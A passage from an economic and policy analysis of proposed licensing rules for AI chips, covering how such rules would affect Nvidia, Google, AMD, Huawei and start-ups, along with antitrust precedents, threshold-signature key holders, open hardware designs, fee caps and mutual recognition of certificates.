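A certification rule could speed up this shift or slow it down, depending on its wording. If the law applied only when a maker sells a chip, Google could install TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out without a certificate. Nvidia, which sells nearly everything it makes, would carry the whole burden. If this exemption moved ten percentage points of capacity from Nvidia to Google, the HHI would fall from 4,500 to about 3,950. The market would be less concentrated, but a regulator who cares about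 safety could hardly accept the exemption, because the rule would not cover a large part of the computing behind the most capable models.

If the law covered in-house chips as well, their designers would cope better than you would expect from their individual volumes. Broadcom and Marvell handle about 95 per cent of the market for helping companies design custom chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom alone has six such customers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it could develop one licence check and spread the cost over all of them. A start-up working alone would have to bear the full cost itself.

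Nvidia's advantage also depends on the kind of work. A UBS analyst quoted in Mint thought Google's TPU v7 was about equal to Nvidia's best Blackwell chip for inference but half as fast for training. A model that takes 35–50 days to train on Nvidia's chips would take about three months on TPUs. A rule that applied only to training would therefore cover the work customers find hardest to move off Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could pass on more of the cost.

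### Makers outside the rule

An American law would not reach Huawei's sales in China. Export controls already restrict Nvidia's sales there but not Huawei's, and Huawei has gained as a result. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, leaving it with 34 per cent of the market, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 chips to 572,000, giving it 28 per cent. The shares in that report imply an HHI of at least 2,040, less than half the world figure.

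Buyers in other countries might also prefer a chip that American agencies cannot switch off. Huawei shipped only 3 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, so it cannot yet serve many of them. The risk to Nvidia would grow with Huawei's production.

The expected effects differ by maker:

| Maker | If the rule covers every chip | If in-house chips are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Small gain, mostly from AMD's and start-ups' delays | Loses share to Google and Amazon |
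| Google | Small gain | Large gain on chips it keeps; chips it sells need certificates |
| Amazon | Little change | Gain |
| AMD | Loses sales if its certificate is late | Loses more, because its largest customers can design their own |
| Start-ups | Lose most, relative to their sales | Lose most, unless a large buyer adopts their design |
| Huawei | Little change in China; shut out where the rule applies | The same |

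### Antitrust law as a limit on Nvidia

Competition authorities have investigated Nvidia for years. French officials reportedly searched its offices in September 2023. In 2024 the US Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia's conduct in AI chips. China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. That November the White House said Beijing would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. By the end of 2025 none of these inquiries had produced a final ruling that Nvidia had abused its position in AI chips.

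Nvidia's recent deals gave regulators more to look at. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $20 billion for technology from Groq, a start-up that makes inference chips, and hired many of its staff. Mint describes the deal as a nonexclusive licence, while Air Street Press says Nvidia acquired the company. A licence can avoid the merger review that a purchase would normally need. Groq's sales were too small to change any HHI, but its chips appeared in research papers more often than any other start-up's. The cloud revenue-sharing scheme followed in 2026, and Nvidia's own employees raised antitrust worries about it.

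A licensing law could weaken antitrust enforcement in two ways. First, antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Pennington* (1965). Second, courts sometimes hold that a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law, as the Supreme Court did for share offerings in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Congress can prevent the second problem by stating in the statute that antitrust law still applies, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

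### Who should hold the keys

Petrie thought that the chip maker should probably not sign the licences, and competition is another reason for this. If Nvidia were the approver for everyone, AMD would have to show its unreleased chips to its main competitor, and a model provider that wanted to move from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs would need Nvidia's signature. Nvidia could obstruct the move without refusing it, by spending a few weeks on extra questions that an outsider could not easily tell from careful work.

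O'Gara and colleagues argue for government oversight because public bodies are less subject to commercial pressure. This seems right about the conflict between makers. But the largest maker could still have the most influence on the regulator, and Nvidia's part in the talks over its export licences is a reason to take that risk seriously. A public approver could also be slow, and delays hurt the makers with the least money. Certifying the security part of a chip separately would partly help, because a maker could put an approved part in a new design without restarting certification.

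A public approver with a single secret key could also still switch off a country's chips, a danger raised in the replies to porby. A threshold signature reduces this risk by splitting the key among several holders and requiring a minimum number of them to sign. Suppose there are five holders and any three can approve. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted in a given year, the chance that three or more were corrupted would be about 0.1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the chance that three or more are out of action, which would stop anyone getting a licence. Bodies under one government are unlikely to be fully independent, so both risks are probably higher than this calculation suggests.

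Because the maker would still hold its firmware key, it could issue an update that made licensing work badly alongside a competitor's equipment. The approver would therefore need to test firmware updates as well as new chips.

### Open designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the source of the guarantee processor described earlier, known as FlexHEG, proposes to make the whole system open source. Any maker could then build the same processor, and outsiders could inspect it for back doors. Security would depend on the keys and the tamper-proof enclosure much more than on keeping the design secret. A companion report on international uses considers rules that change only through cryptographically signed updates, which several governments could control together.

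A common design would help competition mainly because makers would share much of the fixed cost. If governments or the whole industry paid for a design that covered $400 million of the hypothetical $500 million, each maker would have to spend only the other $100 million, to fit the processor and enclosure to its own chip. For the start-up, that would still be a fifth of a year's sales.

The committee that looks after a shared design could favour large makers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a plastic conduit for electrical wiring threatened sales of steel conduit. The plastic conduit's maker asked the private association behind the main American electrical code to approve it. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies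 could not claim the protection that covers lobbying a government. Chip makers that packed a private standards body would run the same legal risk, but the plastic conduit's maker waited years for its damages. Limiting each company's votes would be a cheaper protection than a lawsuit.

### Fee caps and mutual recognition

A cap on fees would limit the commission but would not prevent delays in approval. Since 2015, the EU has capped the fees that banks charge each other on consumer card payments at 0.2 per cent for debit cards and 0.3 per cent for credit cards. A 0.3 per cent charge on Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been about $81 million, too little to matter to Nvidia. A capped gatekeeper could still raise its chip prices if the approvals gave it more market power, so a cap works best when the gatekeeper sells no chips.

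A public approver could cover its costs with a small charge on each chip. If it spent $200 million a year, the charge would be about $13 on each of the 15.8 million AI chips that DIGITIMES expects makers to ship in 2026. A start-up selling 20,000 chips would pay about $250,000, so the fee would not be an obstacle, though the engineering still would be. Similarly, a small company can avoid the US Food and Drug Administration's fee on its first new drug application but still has to pay for its trials.

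Makers that sell in several countries would need mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's certificates. Without it, a maker facing five approvers would pay for five sets of tests, and the smallest makers would drop the smaller markets first. Around 30 countries already recognise each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but since 2014 this has generally covered only the lower levels of testing. A chip that must resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory needs the higher levels, where governments have been least willing to rely on foreign inspectors.
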